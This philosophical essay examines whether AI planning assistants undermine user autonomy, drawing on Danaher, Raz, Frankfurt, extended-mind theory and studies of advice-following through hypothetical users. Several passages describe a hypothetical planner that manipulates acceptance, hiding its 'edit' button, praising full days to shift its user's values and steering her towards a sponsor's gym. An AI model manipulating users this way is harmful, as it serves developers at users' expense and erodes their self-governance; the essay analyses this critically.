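If a planner changes what Ines enjoys, it matters which of her preferences are really hers, a question that philosophical accounts of autonomy address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as one who governs herself, acting on desires and considerations that outside forces haven't simply imposed on her. Accounts of autonomy usually require competence (including reasoning and self-control), authenticity (acting on desires that are one's own), or both. Autonomy therefore differs from freedom, since Ines is free to edit the tuned plan even if her wish to accept it isn't her own.

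A person can also lack autonomy in one part of her life and have it in others. The encyclopedia's example is a smoker who can't control her smoking but is otherwise autonomous. A planner could therefore undermine Ines's autonomy over her mornings without undermining it elsewhere.

### Danaher's argument and Raz's conditions

Danaher examines an argument that AI assistants do far more damage than that:

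1. Personal autonomy and responsibility are essential for meaning, happiness and self-fulfilment.
2. Widespread use of AI assistance undermines autonomy and responsibility.
3. So widespread use of AI assistance undermines meaning, happiness and self-fulfilment.

Danaher accepts the first premise for now but questions the second. One reason to believe the second is that assistants can separate what a person chooses from what happens. If a robot vacuums on a timer, its owner can take credit for buying the robot and not much else. Danaher doesn't mind this for chores, since people can only put effort into so many things. When the booking agent pays for Ines's swim, it takes away little of her achievement, because she still has to do the swimming.

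The other reason is that assistants affect the choice itself. David Krakauer compares recommender systems to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, which made sailors stop caring about getting home. Evgeny Morozov fears that people will carry out suggestions without knowing the reasons behind them. Danaher tests these worries against three conditions that Raz sets for autonomous choice, which are separate from his conditions for legitimate authority:

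- Rationality: the choice rests on a rationale that the person can understand.
- Optionality: she has an adequate range of valuable options.
- Independence: nobody coerces or manipulates her.

Pavel seems to fail the rationality condition, because he can't say why his tax return is scheduled for three. Danaher replies that a person who defers to a recommendation still has some control over the decision to defer, and can understand the reasons for deferring without understanding the recommendation. Pavel can say that he used to miss deadlines and misses fewer with the planner.

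But such a rationale may hold in general and fail on a particular morning. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that AI systems rarely give any sign that they are failing. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and pilots have warning lights, but a bad recommendation looks much like a good one. Suppose something personal is at stake on 20 mornings out of 100, and the planner gets six of those wrong and four of the other 80. It is right on 90 mornings, which gives Ines a good reason to defer to it in general. But if she would get 16 of the 20 personal mornings right by herself, compared with the planner's 14, she has no such reason on those days, and she can't tell this from the overall figure. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning users when a case is unlike those the system learnt from.

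Reasons for deferring also do little to help the neighbour who wants to know why Ines turned down coffee. "The planner is usually right" explains her refusal without mentioning anything about him. Danaher accepts something similar in discussing apps that send messages to romantic partners. A text saying that someone has arrived safely only has to be true, but part of the value of "I love you" may be that the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Some evidence suggests that people care about an adviser's reasons as well as its recommendations. Park and colleagues found that participants seeking advice favoured an adviser that reasoned from their preferred values, even when its recommendation didn't come from those values. The preference weakened when they considered the same advisers for tasks that gave the AI more autonomy.

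Danaher sees a serious threat to rationality only if deferring becomes completely automatic. Even then, Danaher finds it paradoxical to object, because people cycle, drive and greet each other without conscious thought, and critics of AI assistants rarely object to that. One reply is that people have more control over their own habits than over software. Danaher doubts this, because culture also instils habits that serve other people's ends, such as automatic deference to those of higher rank. But the reply is stronger than Danaher allows. If Ines swims every Tuesday out of habit, she will swim next Tuesday. If her habit is to press "accept" on the software's plan, the developers can change what she does next Tuesday by changing the plan.

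Danaher thinks assistants may help with optionality. People with too many films or errands to choose from can get stuck or regret their choice, and a filter leaves them a manageable number of options that suit their preferences. Danaher notes that the evidence for this effect of abundant choice is mixed. Under either the single plan or the tuned plan, Ines can still do anything on Tuesday that she could have done without it.

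Over a year they may do less well. A filter that suits her present preferences will tend to leave out whatever might change them. If she declines coffee three times, the software may stop proposing it, and she will have fewer chances to discover that she likes the neighbour. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues more generally that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the person's future selves. How much this matters depends on what counts as an adequate range of options. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that the standard is considerably more demanding than philosophers commonly assume, and that they should consider the best range for a person, not merely an adequate one.

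Danaher concedes most on independence. Coercion would be fairly easy to recognise, for example if a health app threatened its user with higher insurance premiums. An app that makes her feel guilty for being 2,000 steps short of her daily target is a harder case, and so is the tuned plan. Danaher argues that outside forces have always shaped people's preferences, that the public can hold a few well-known companies to account, and that nobody has to use an assistant. A user is also the final authority on whether a choice made her happy, so she can reject an assistant whose suggestions don't make her happy.

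The veto protects Ines only against influence that she notices or that leaves her dissatisfied. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's recommendation and evidence stayed the same, but some participants received arguments tailored to their circumstances. Tailoring raised the rate of reconsideration from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent but did not detectably change participants' ratings of the AI, including how likeable or trustworthy they found it. Such arguments needn't be manipulative, because a person's circumstances may give her good reason to change her mind. But people's opinion of an adviser is evidently a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. Ines can also easily be wrong about whether a different Tuesday would have made her happier, even if she can't be wrong about whether this one made her happy.

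So the single plan can meet Raz's conditions, at least for a user with a good reason to defer. The tuned plan meets them only if its tuning isn't manipulative. Opening with the swim because Ines would want the reminder probably isn't manipulative, but hiding "edit" because she then edits less probably is, since it reduces her edits whether or not she has a reason to make them.

### Endorsing the desire that moves her

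Harry Frankfurt looked for autonomy in how a person's desires relate to each other. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains the idea with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act. The willing addict wants the desire to move him, and would try to get the craving back if he lost it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him.

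Suppose Ines accepts Tuesday's tuned plan because she doesn't want to break her nine-day streak. She may wish she didn't care about the streak, be glad that it gets her out of bed, or never have thought about it. On Frankfurt's account, her acceptance is fully her own only if she is glad to be moved by that desire. The same tuned plan can therefore be compatible with one user's autonomy but not another's, and this is also true of the single plan. This explains how someone can welcome pressure, as Ines does when she asks her planner to get her to the pool.

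The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out two difficulties. The first is what identifying with a desire means. It might mean acknowledging the desire, but then the unwilling addict identifies with his craving too. If it means approving of the desire, the account excludes too much, since people disapprove of many traits that are authentically theirs. Ines's reluctance to ring the dentist is as much hers as her liking for swimming. The second difficulty is a regress. Whatever produced her desire to keep the run going may also have produced her approval of that desire, and a still higher desire could be tainted in the same way.

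Frankfurt later answered the regress by appealing to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Gerald Dworkin, who defended Odysseus's decision to be tied up, added a requirement of procedural independence, meaning that manipulation and similar interference mustn't distort a person's reflection on her desires. On his version, Ines can remain autonomous if the tuned plan affects what she wants on Tuesday but not how she evaluates those desires. Neither approach restricts the values she may end up with. Reath (1998) notes in *Autonomy, ethical* that other philosophers do, requiring that an autonomous person be able to revise her values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones.

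### Competence and authenticity

Buijsman and colleagues argue that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, and they assess these one domain at a time. A programmer who relies on an AI may become less able to write code herself. They don't consider this a problem if she gets better at producing the software she wants. They worry more about people losing autonomy over their decisions and values.

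On their account, the single plan mainly threatens competence, because Ines can't tell on which mornings the plan is good and may lose the skill of planning. The tuned plan may also threaten authenticity. They take a historical view of authenticity, like those of John Christman and Alfred Mele, on which a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to have her values. They propose as a basic condition that she must in principle be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits her "practical identity", the central commitments that structure how she sees the world and acts.

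Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one answer. Participants tended to write what the model favoured and to give similar opinions afterwards. Only 10 per cent detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it contradicted it. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors after the researchers took the AI away. These studies support the claim that people pick up an AI's bias without noticing, but the researchers measured the effect soon after the interaction. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesise that such shifts build up over years into inauthentic values.

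The awareness condition is also hard to set at the right strength. Ines could in principle discover almost any change in her values by rereading old diaries or asking a friend, so requiring only that she could discover a change would rule out hardly any. Requiring her to notice each change as it happened would rule out most of what she learnt from her parents.

### A contented user, a husband and a coin

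Clara is pleased with every plan her software produces and would be just as pleased with any other, even one that left out all her paid work. She feels no restlessness or resistance, so by Frankfurt's later standard her choices are her own. That seems wrong, because her approval has nothing to do with what is in the plan. An account of autonomy that requires competence explains the problem better than Frankfurt's does, since Clara's endorsement doesn't respond to reasons. Such an account can still treat an easy-going person's choices as their own, because that person would accept many different plans but object to one that missed a deadline.

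Anton has followed his wife's suggestions about their weekends for thirty years. He can't always say why she suggests the lake, but he knows that she knows him, so he has the kind of rationale that Danaher describes. He can also tell when she is tired or cross and gives her suggestions less weight then, whereas a planner's user lacks that kind of warning. Anton knows that his love of walking came from her. Raz, Frankfurt, and Buijsman and colleagues would presumably all count him as autonomous. Some theorists also require what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls substantive independence. They deny that a person living under another's command is autonomous, even if he freely chose to live that way. That is persuasive if Anton couldn't safely refuse to go to the lake. But if they also deny autonomy to everyone whose partner plans the weekends, the encyclopedia's objection applies: "autonomous"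 becomes a name for ways of life that the theorist approves of.

A third person tosses a coin to settle every question about her day. A coin can't threaten her, flatter her or learn what makes her agree, so her independence is complete. She defers to it because she hates deciding, which is an intelligible reason, and she fully endorses the policy. As long as her options are decent, she seems to meet Raz's conditions as Danaher interprets them, and Frankfurt's too. Yet her values shape her days only through the options she writes down for each toss.

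The coin is therefore a problem for Danaher's point about deferring. Understanding why one defers isn't enough for the resulting choice to express one's values, at least when a lot depends on the choice. Whatever one defers to must also respond to the relevant reasons. Pavel's planner and the tuned plan's schedule do this to some extent, but the tuned plan's presentation responds only to what makes Ines press "accept".

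### The cost of refusing help

Someone troubled by all this could plan without software, but Koralus argues that she can then lose agency, the ability to act effectively on her choices. As decisions grow in number and complexity, people without help may become ineffective, especially if they compete with others who accept it, and may eventually lose faith in their ability to act at all. But if they accept help, they risk losing autonomy and ending up with what Koralus, borrowing a phrase from Brendan McCord, calls "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that steer their lives no longer originate with them.

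The dilemma is fairly mild for Ines, who has six things to fit into a Tuesday and could use the ranked list. It would be more serious if every insurer, school and client expected her to compare hundreds of offers a week. But even now, refusing help doesn't necessarily make her more self-governing, as her long delay in seeing the dentist suggests.

Koralus's solution is to distinguish a person's own changes of mind from those that others impose on her. The distinction is hardest to draw when the tool has changed the standards she uses to judge it.

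### When the planner has shaped its user's standards

Suppose Ines uses the tuned plan for a year. The software learns that she accepts more plans when it praises her for completing full days, so it praises her often. In January she cares equally about getting work done and seeing people, but by December she gives work four times as much weight. She takes a typical day from the planner and a typical day she would arrange herself, and scores both out of ten for work and out of ten for seeing people.

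| | Work done | Time with people | Overall, by her January values | Overall, by her December values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's day | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Her own day | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

She should have dropped the planner by the values she held in January, but by her December values she should keep it, and she can say why. She endorses it wholeheartedly, although the days it plans are no better than they were. Koralus describes this danger in general terms. People partly discover their values by making decisions, so tools that help with many decisions could shape the criteria people use, including when they decide whether to keep using those tools.

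Ines can't settle the matter by going back to her January values. Someone who comes to love the cello may also be living in a way her earlier self would have rejected, and nobody thinks her love of music is false for that reason. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a proposal by Pettigrew that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and anticipated future values. If Ines's January and December values count equally, the planner's day scores 6.9 and her own 6.35. The planner's lead would have been larger if it had changed her more, so this method is a poor way to judge a tool that can change its users.

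Coming from outside doesn't discredit her December values either. If it did, upbringing would discredit nearly everyone's values. Parents shape children's values before the children have any of their own by which to judge their parents'. But a good upbringing also teaches children to argue and puts them among people who disagree with their parents. An upbringing that taught them only to approve of their parents would raise the same doubts as the planner does.

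A friend who keeps taking Ines to concerts may change her tastes as much as any software. But Ines also influences her friend, and a good friend would stop if she saw that Ines was miserable, even if Ines kept saying yes. The tuned plan would continue unchanged as long as she pressed "accept". It is more like advertising, which also aims at a particular response. But Ines knows that an advertiser wants to sell her something, and she doesn't use advertisements to decide whether she has had a good week, as she may well use her run of completed days.

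These are differences of degree, as Danaher would expect, but together they make the planner's influence unusually hard to correct. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about changes in a person's values than about manipulation of a single act. Removing the AI may restore her competence, but if her values have changed, she has no obvious standard to return to, and part of her will resist going back.

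They suggest "positive friction", pauses or prompts that lead a user to reflect. Ines's planner might ask her once a month whether she meant to see fewer people. If she learns that the software praised full days because praise raised her acceptance rate, and she still prefers full days, her endorsement counts for more than it did. But she will judge this news by her December values, so the regress in Frankfurt's account returns. Software that tried to work out her real values would face a similar problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant serving expressed wants will reinforce passing impulses, while one that infers "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto what a user does.

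Koralus has a different test. A person owns a changed view, wherever the influence came from, if the change helps her towards judgements that would stay the same under an appropriate range of further questions. In Koralus's example, a hurried customer usually orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would choose the same after careful thought. A large banner showing what is popular today makes him order something else for fear of missing out, which isn't a reason he would stand by on reflection. The tuned plan's line about nine days running looks a lot like that banner.

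The customer doesn't have to go through the questions every time. Someone who has stocked his fridge with care can eat whatever comes to hand, because he would approve of it if he stopped to think. The same may be true of Pavel's single plan, in which case following it each morning without reflection can still be his own choice. Clara doesn't meet this condition, since she presumably would stop approving of a plan without any paid work if she were asked about the rent.

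To apply the test to Ines in December, a friend could ask when she last saw the neighbour, or whether she would care about her run of days if nothing counted them. If these questions change her preference for full days, it was never very secure. If she keeps it, it may be her own, or the planner may have changed her so thoroughly that her answers have changed too. The test therefore depends a good deal on who chooses the questions. Koralus would draw them from communities of people trying to find the truth, and hopes to build AI agents that raise them as a philosophy tutor would, without pushing a conclusion.

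An AI may influence people even when it avoids pushing a conclusion. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with one of three language models, which withheld recommendations and left the decision to them. On average, their value priorities shifted towards personal concerns, but their ratings of the models were favourable and didn't reflect this. The shift was temporary, and the dilemmas weren't the participants' own. Koralus also concedes that asking questions doesn't guarantee autonomy, and requires the system itself to seek the truth. But a system that seeks the truth can still have an unnoticed slant, so at least some of the questions should come from people who don't use the same software.

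*Disputing Autonomy* criticises accounts like Frankfurt's and Dworkin's for treating autonomy as a metaphysical matter rather than a practical one, which people claim for themselves and dispute in others. A friend does something similar when telling Ines, "That's the planner talking." Examining her desires won't settle the argument, but she could put the planner away for a month and have coffee with the neighbour every week. If she then went back to full days because she still preferred them, her friend's case would be much weaker. A lasting preference isn't proof, since thorough conditioning lasts too, but she would at least be comparing the planner's days with days she had recently lived rather than ones she remembered from January.

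## Habit, skill and tools as parts of the mind

That experiment assumes that the planner is not part of Ines. Some philosophers would question this. If a tool can become part of a person's mind, taking the planner away changes Ines as well as her circumstances, and it makes little sense to ask whether she or the planner decides.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If they did this in their heads, everyone would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason not to call it thinking when it happens on a screen.

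They then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. They identify four features that make the notebook part of his mind:

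1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

"The Extended Mind" (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes four conditions for counting the information in a notebook among its owner's beliefs: the owner consults the notebook regularly, can easily get the information from it, automatically trusts that information, and consciously endorsed it in the past. The paper treats the first three as crucial and the fourth as arguable, since people may also acquire beliefs without noticing, for example through subliminal perception. A diary that its owner often forgets to consult counts less clearly as part of her mind. Other people can also count, such as a waiter who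 remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

Pavel's planner does well on the first three conditions. He never starts a working day without it, it is always on his phone, and he accepts what he reads. Parsell (2006) treats automatic endorsement as the most critical condition. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, explain that Otto doesn't scrutinise his notebook as he might a suspect news source. If deference marks the boundary of the mind, the same uncritical habit seems both to make the planner part of Pavel and to let it determine what he does. Ines checks every line and so governs her own day, but her checking keeps the planner outside her mind.

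Part of the conflict disappears because Otto's entry only gives him an address. The deference test covers only verdicts about what to do, and Otto himself decided to visit the museum. Even if he had written "museum, Tuesday at three", he would be carrying out a decision he had already made. The entry would record the result of his own weighing of the reasons, which Pavel did not do for his plan.

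The fourth condition captures this difference. If that condition is necessary, Ines's calendar can be part of her mind, because she typed in the eleven o'clock call, but Pavel's single plan can't be part of his. Requiring people to endorse each entry would be too strict, though. The ranked list uses a rule Ines chose to put tasks in an order she has never seen, and that order seems as much hers as the rule is. Pavel could similarly argue that he endorsed all his planner's future output in January, when he resolved to follow it.

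### When someone else controls the tool

A blanket endorsement of this kind can go badly wrong. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines an evil demon who controls the beliefs of a woman named Elsa. The demon never sleeps, and Elsa receives the beliefs without effort and can't help accepting them. She once gave him control willingly, because she wanted to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs and mistook him for a virtuous creature. The demon arguably meets all four conditions. Yet if Elsa wondered whether a demon was controlling her thoughts, she would surely be wondering about something outside herself.

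Gertler concludes that only current thoughts and experiences are part of the mind in the sense that defines the self. This excludes Otto's notebook, and it also excludes everyone's stored memories. Clark and Chalmers had already objected that such a view reduces the self to a bundle of passing states and threatens its continuity. Gertler replies that the states can belong together because they have a common source, which needn't be one of those states, just as a factory isn't one of the cars it makes.

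Neither view shows that a planner can't direct its user. According to Gertler, both Ines's own memory and her planner are outside her mind, so being outside it can't be what makes something direct her. Clark and Chalmers could accept that the demon is part of Elsa's mind, but he would still control her, and she wouldn't govern herself just because he was part of it. People can still ask who determines what a mind contains, and for what purpose, wherever the mind ends.

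Clark and Chalmers deliberately leave open whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook. With planners, the question comes up often, because their developers can change them overnight. Suppose one update to Pavel's planner corrects its estimates of travel time, and another makes it favour a gym that pays the developers. He would accept the next morning's plan just as readily after either. The first update does him no harm, so having somebody else maintain the tool isn't objectionable in itself. The second matters because Pavel trusts the planner because of its past performance, and it no longer selects his activities in the way that earned his trust.

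Whether Pavel would find out depends on how he checks the planner. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* describes a further condition, proposed by Carter and Kallestrup, that the user must have a reliable and non-circular basis for endorsing the tool's reliability. This is a problem for Otto, who can't use his notebook to establish that the notebook is reliable. Pavel has some independent evidence, because his clients complain when he is late. But if he judges the planner by the number of completed days it displays, his reasoning is circular. He also couldn't learn anything about the gym from his clients' complaints, because he could go there three times a week and still meet every deadline.

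Timms and Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding* uses "scaffolding" to mean external structure that people use to think, and calls it hostile when it serves someone else's interests by exploiting people's capacity to rely on it. The updated planner's tuned plan fits this description if the developers profit from Ines's acceptances at her expense.

Treating such a tool as part of Ines's mind would make the complaint against its developers more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. Palermos, in *Mind my extended mind*, argues that if they are right about the mind, damaging a device that someone thinks with could literally count as assault. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* similarly holds that outside control of people's devices is a much more serious ethical issue if their thinking runs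 through those devices. By this reasoning, hiding Ines's "edit" button would be closer to meddling with her memory than to rearranging a shop.

Developers might still welcome the extended view because it could shift blame to users, but it would not clear them of responsibility. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is merely her tool, responsibility seems to fall on its developer. If it is part of her mind, the decisions were her own, and people are normally responsible for their own decisions. Even then, the developer would be like a surgeon who altered Inga's memory so that she walked to 51st Street. The surgeon would be to blame even though the mistake was in her head.

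### Habits and outside automation

Habits, like some software, spare people from making conscious choices, and few people doubt that a person's habits are their own. Danaher's "paradox of internal automaticity" is that critics who object to software for bypassing conscious intention rarely object to habits that do the same.

Saying "I love you" back to a partner by reflex seems no better than letting an app send the words. Danaher considers three ways critics of the app could respond to this comparison.

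People who object to AI assistants could accept that acting on reflex is just as bad. Their objection would then be part of a general objection to thoughtlessness, and would apply only where conscious attention matters.

They could appeal to people's greater control over their own habits, though Danaher doubts that this separates habits from software cleanly.

Or they could give habits the benefit of the doubt because habits have deeper biological and cultural roots. Danaher expects this answer to disappoint anyone who wants a justification. It is weak by itself, because a craving for sugar also has deep roots.

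The paradox doesn't require inner and outer influences to be alike in every respect. In another paper, *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher compares technologies that change how the brain handles moral information with those that push people towards good behaviour through outside signals. As the title suggests, he sees possible political advantages in the inner kind.

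Bauer and Dubljević (2020), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, reject the paradox because they deny that internal and external automaticity are roughly equivalent. They argue that people should accept a large degree of internal automaticity because their sense of autonomy depends on it, but they don't think the same is true of external automaticity. Habits also have different justifications, since people approve of some on reflection, learn others from their society and inherit others through evolution. Their example of external automaticity is Robin, a driver who trusts a navigation assistant that gives poor directions, possibly because its provider has a contract to send drivers to a certain business.

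Bauer and Dubljević are right that people need habits in order to govern themselves. Someone who had to choose every word deliberately could hardly finish an argument. But this is a reason to have habits in general, and some external automation is just as harmless. For example, Ines's bank pays her rent every month by standing order. She chose the sum and the date, and the payments stay the same until she changes them. By contrast, a hypnotist's suggestion might work entirely inside her head and serve only the hypnotist.

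Whether a routine can change without the person's involvement, and for whose benefit, matters more than whether it is inside or outside the person. Most habits do well by this standard and a lot of software does badly, which may be why the contrast between inner and outer seems natural.

### The abacus and the calculator

A habit is also something a person has learnt to do, and only some tools leave their users with such an ability. In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes complementary cognitive artefacts from competitive ones. The abacus is complementary because expert users can eventually put it aside and calculate with a mental model of it. The calculator is competitive because people who lose it are no better at arithmetic than when they started. Krakauer also counts satellite navigation and machine-learning systems as competitive.

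Danaher questions this division in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Someone who thinks best with a pen and notepad may always need them, but she still does the thinking herself. Danaher therefore suggests a further group of tools that people work with permanently, and suspects that tools fall along a spectrum. Tools can also change a task instead of taking it over. Remembering errands with a to-do list means writing the list, keeping it somewhere and looking at it, whereas remembering them without one means searching one's memory.

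The ranked list resembles an abacus, since Ines can learn to apply "nearest deadline first" in her head. The calendar is more like the notepad. The single plan resembles a calculator, because it gives her a finished schedule for the day without showing how the software arrived at it.

A tool can be competitive in Krakauer's sense even if its user has lost no skill. Suppose Ines plans 70 mornings out of 100 well before she gets the single plan, and 90 with it. After a year she gives it up. If she now plans 80 well, it has taught her something. If she plans 70 well, it is competitive in this sense, although she is no worse than when she started. She has become worse only if she plans fewer than 70 well. Even at 70, she may have missed an improvement, if a year of planning for herself would have brought her to 75. The experiment in *Borrowed or kept?* allows for this possibility. Everyone writes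 a second essay without AI, so the researchers can compare people who adopted AI output earlier with people who never used AI.

### The argument from lost skill

The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people increase the number of important things they can do without thinking. He compared thinking to cavalry charges in a battle, which commanders must save for decisive moments. On this view, an assistant that plans a translator's day leaves the translator more thought for the translation.

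Nicholas Carr objects in *The Glass Cage* (2014) that people who rely on such help may lose the capacity they hoped to save. As Danaher recounts, Carr draws on the "generation effect", the finding that people remember material better when they have to work harder to memorise it. He also cites an experiment by van Nimwegen and colleagues with a puzzle about getting missionaries across a river. Participants whose software showed which moves the rules allowed were quicker at first, but those without these prompts eventually solved the puzzle more efficiently, made fewer wrong moves, and remembered the solution better eight months later.

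Danaher accepts that reliance on AI probably weakens some abilities but denies that this is always bad. Danaher's example is a bank's software that sorts spending into categories and suggests savings. Danaher no longer tracks daily spending mentally, yet saves more each month and never enjoyed the work. Carr's argument holds only if the damage spreads beyond the task the software took over, or affects an ability that people value for its own sake. Carr and others argue that it does spread, because the internet already leaves people too distracted for sustained thought. Danaher replies that assistance can also free attention. Research by Mullainathan and Shafir suggests that people short of money or time become so absorbed in the shortage that they think less well about other things.

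Danaher would avoid AI assistance when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of skill is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. People should also consider how likely they are to lose access to the tool. On this advice, Ines has little reason to practise fitting a tax return around a phone call, unless her planner often breaks down. She has more reason to keep deciding whom to see, if she values making that decision and not just its result.

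### Losing the stars and losing the day

Suppose Ines's phone breaks after a year with the single plan, and she finds she can't plan a Tuesday. Does this show that the planner had been directing her?

A skipper who uses satellite navigation and can't find her position from the stars may be in serious danger if the receiver fails far from land. But she chose the port, and the receiver only helps her reach it. Even sailors who could navigate by the stars relied on equipment. Krakauer describes the astrolabe, an instrument for identifying stars and planets, as a mechanical expert that mariners carried in place of libraries, charts and mathematicians.

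Part of planning a day is like working out a ship's position. Ines has to see, for example, that five hours of translation won't fit before the dentist, and she could lose that skill without anything else directing her. Deciding whether coffee with the neighbour is worth an hour of work is more like choosing the port. If she can no longer do that, she can't tell a good plan from a bad one, and unlike the skipper who sails into the wrong harbour, she may not know that something has gone wrong.

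Still, being unable to manage without a tool and being directed by it can occur separately. Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, but the notebook doesn't direct him, because he wrote the entry and decided to go. Many people depend on a calendar in the same harmless way and would miss half their appointments without it. Pavel, on the other hand, might follow the app exactly when it works and still plan a good day himself when it crashes, in which case he takes direction without having lost any skill.

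Lost skill matters more for whether Pavel could stop deferring. His considered policy remains his own as long as he can reconsider it, and to do that he needs some idea of what a better day would look like. If he can no longer form that idea, the policy becomes much harder to revoke, even though the "dismiss" button still works.

When someone loses a purely practical skill, it can also become easier for others to influence that person's choices. A driver who knows the streets will notice when the navigation assistant takes a detour past a sponsor's shop, but Robin may not. The skipper is safer, because the operators of navigation satellites gain nothing by sending her to one port instead of another. If Ines forgets how long a translation takes while using an honest single plan, she mostly risks a bad week when it fails. But if her planner's developers earn money from the gym, forgetting means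 she can no longer tell whether "no time for coffee today" is true.

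## What trials and usage data show about following

Would a real user question a line like "no time for coffee today", and how far would it move her if she didn't? Researchers can test this. When advice comes as a number, psychologists have a simple measure of its influence. A person gives her own answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she covers:

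weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Ines plans 40 minutes for her tax return, the planner recommends 60, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 20 possible minutes, so the weight is 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had kept to 40 minutes and 1 if she had accepted 60.

A high weight can be sensible. If Ines's estimates are typically wrong by 20 minutes and the planner's by 10, and their errors are unrelated, her best weight is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8, which gives 56 minutes. A user who always splits the difference would give such a planner too little weight.

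The measure is of limited use for the deference test, because a user will score 1 whether she accepts the planner's verdict in place of her own weighing or is persuaded by a good reason. If the planner mentions that Ines has foreign invoices this year, and she works out that they will take another 20 minutes, she also ends up at 60. Group averages are even harder to interpret. A mean of 0.5 could come from ten people who each moved halfway, or from five who ignored the advice and five who copied it. The measure also can't be applied to the single plan, because it needs a first answer and Ines sees the plan before she has one.

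### Following and making a difference

Most of a planner's recommendations are actions, so an obvious measure is the follow rate, the share of them that the user carries out. This rate doesn't show how many she would have carried out anyway. Suppose that every morning one planner tells Ines to start with the translation, and another tells her to swim before breakfast.

| Recommendation on 100 mornings | Mornings she does it | Mornings she would have done it anyway | Follow rate | Counterfactual effect |
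|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the translation | 90 | 80 | 90% | 10 mornings |
| Swim before breakfast | 30 | 5 | 30% | 25 mornings |

The planner Ines follows less often has more effect on her days. A developer can't calculate the third column from a log of accepted plans, but could estimate it by withholding the recommendation on randomly chosen mornings. Even that comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If a planner gets Ines to the pool on ten mornings when she would have stayed at home, and keeps her at her desk on ten others when she would have gone, it has changed twenty mornings but her total number of swims is the same.

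In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), Amit Sharma, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts concluded that at least 75 per cent of the clicks on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened without them. Someone who buys a tent, for example, often needs a sleeping bag and knows how to search for one. They had nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million Amazon users but couldn't switch the recommendations off, so they looked for products that suddenly drew many more direct visitors while the products recommended beside them did not. If many more people than usual visit a tent's page, but no more than usual go looking for the sleeping bag shown next to it, any extra visits to the sleeping bag through that link are probably due to the recommendation.

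The study is old and covers a single shopping site, and only products that had such a surge. But it shows why a high follow rate is weak evidence even of influence, the least demanding of the three worries people have about planners.

### A trial of personal advice

Advice about one's own life is closer to Ines's situation than shopping is. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent returned and answered questions about what they had done since.

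In the advice groups, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave the control group about four suggestions on hobbies for every ten exchanges, and 59.5 per cent of that group said they had followed its advice. The 16-point difference compares how often people followed two different kinds of advice, so it isn't a counterfactual effect. It doesn't show how many of those told to see a doctor about a bad knee had already meant to go. To find that out, the researchers would have needed a group with the same problems and no chatbot, and would have had to ask both groups about the same actions.

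Participants who found the advice more surprising were somewhat more likely to say they had followed it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people weren't merely reporting what they had already planned to do. If the chatbot had mostly recommended what people already intended, one would expect the opposite correlation.

We can learn little about deference from these figures. Ines and Pavel would both say they had followed the plan, although she weighed it and he didn't. Luettgau and colleagues did have a rough measure of active involvement, which combined the number of messages a participant wrote with the questions and objections in them. It had no detectable relation to whether participants followed the chatbot's advice.

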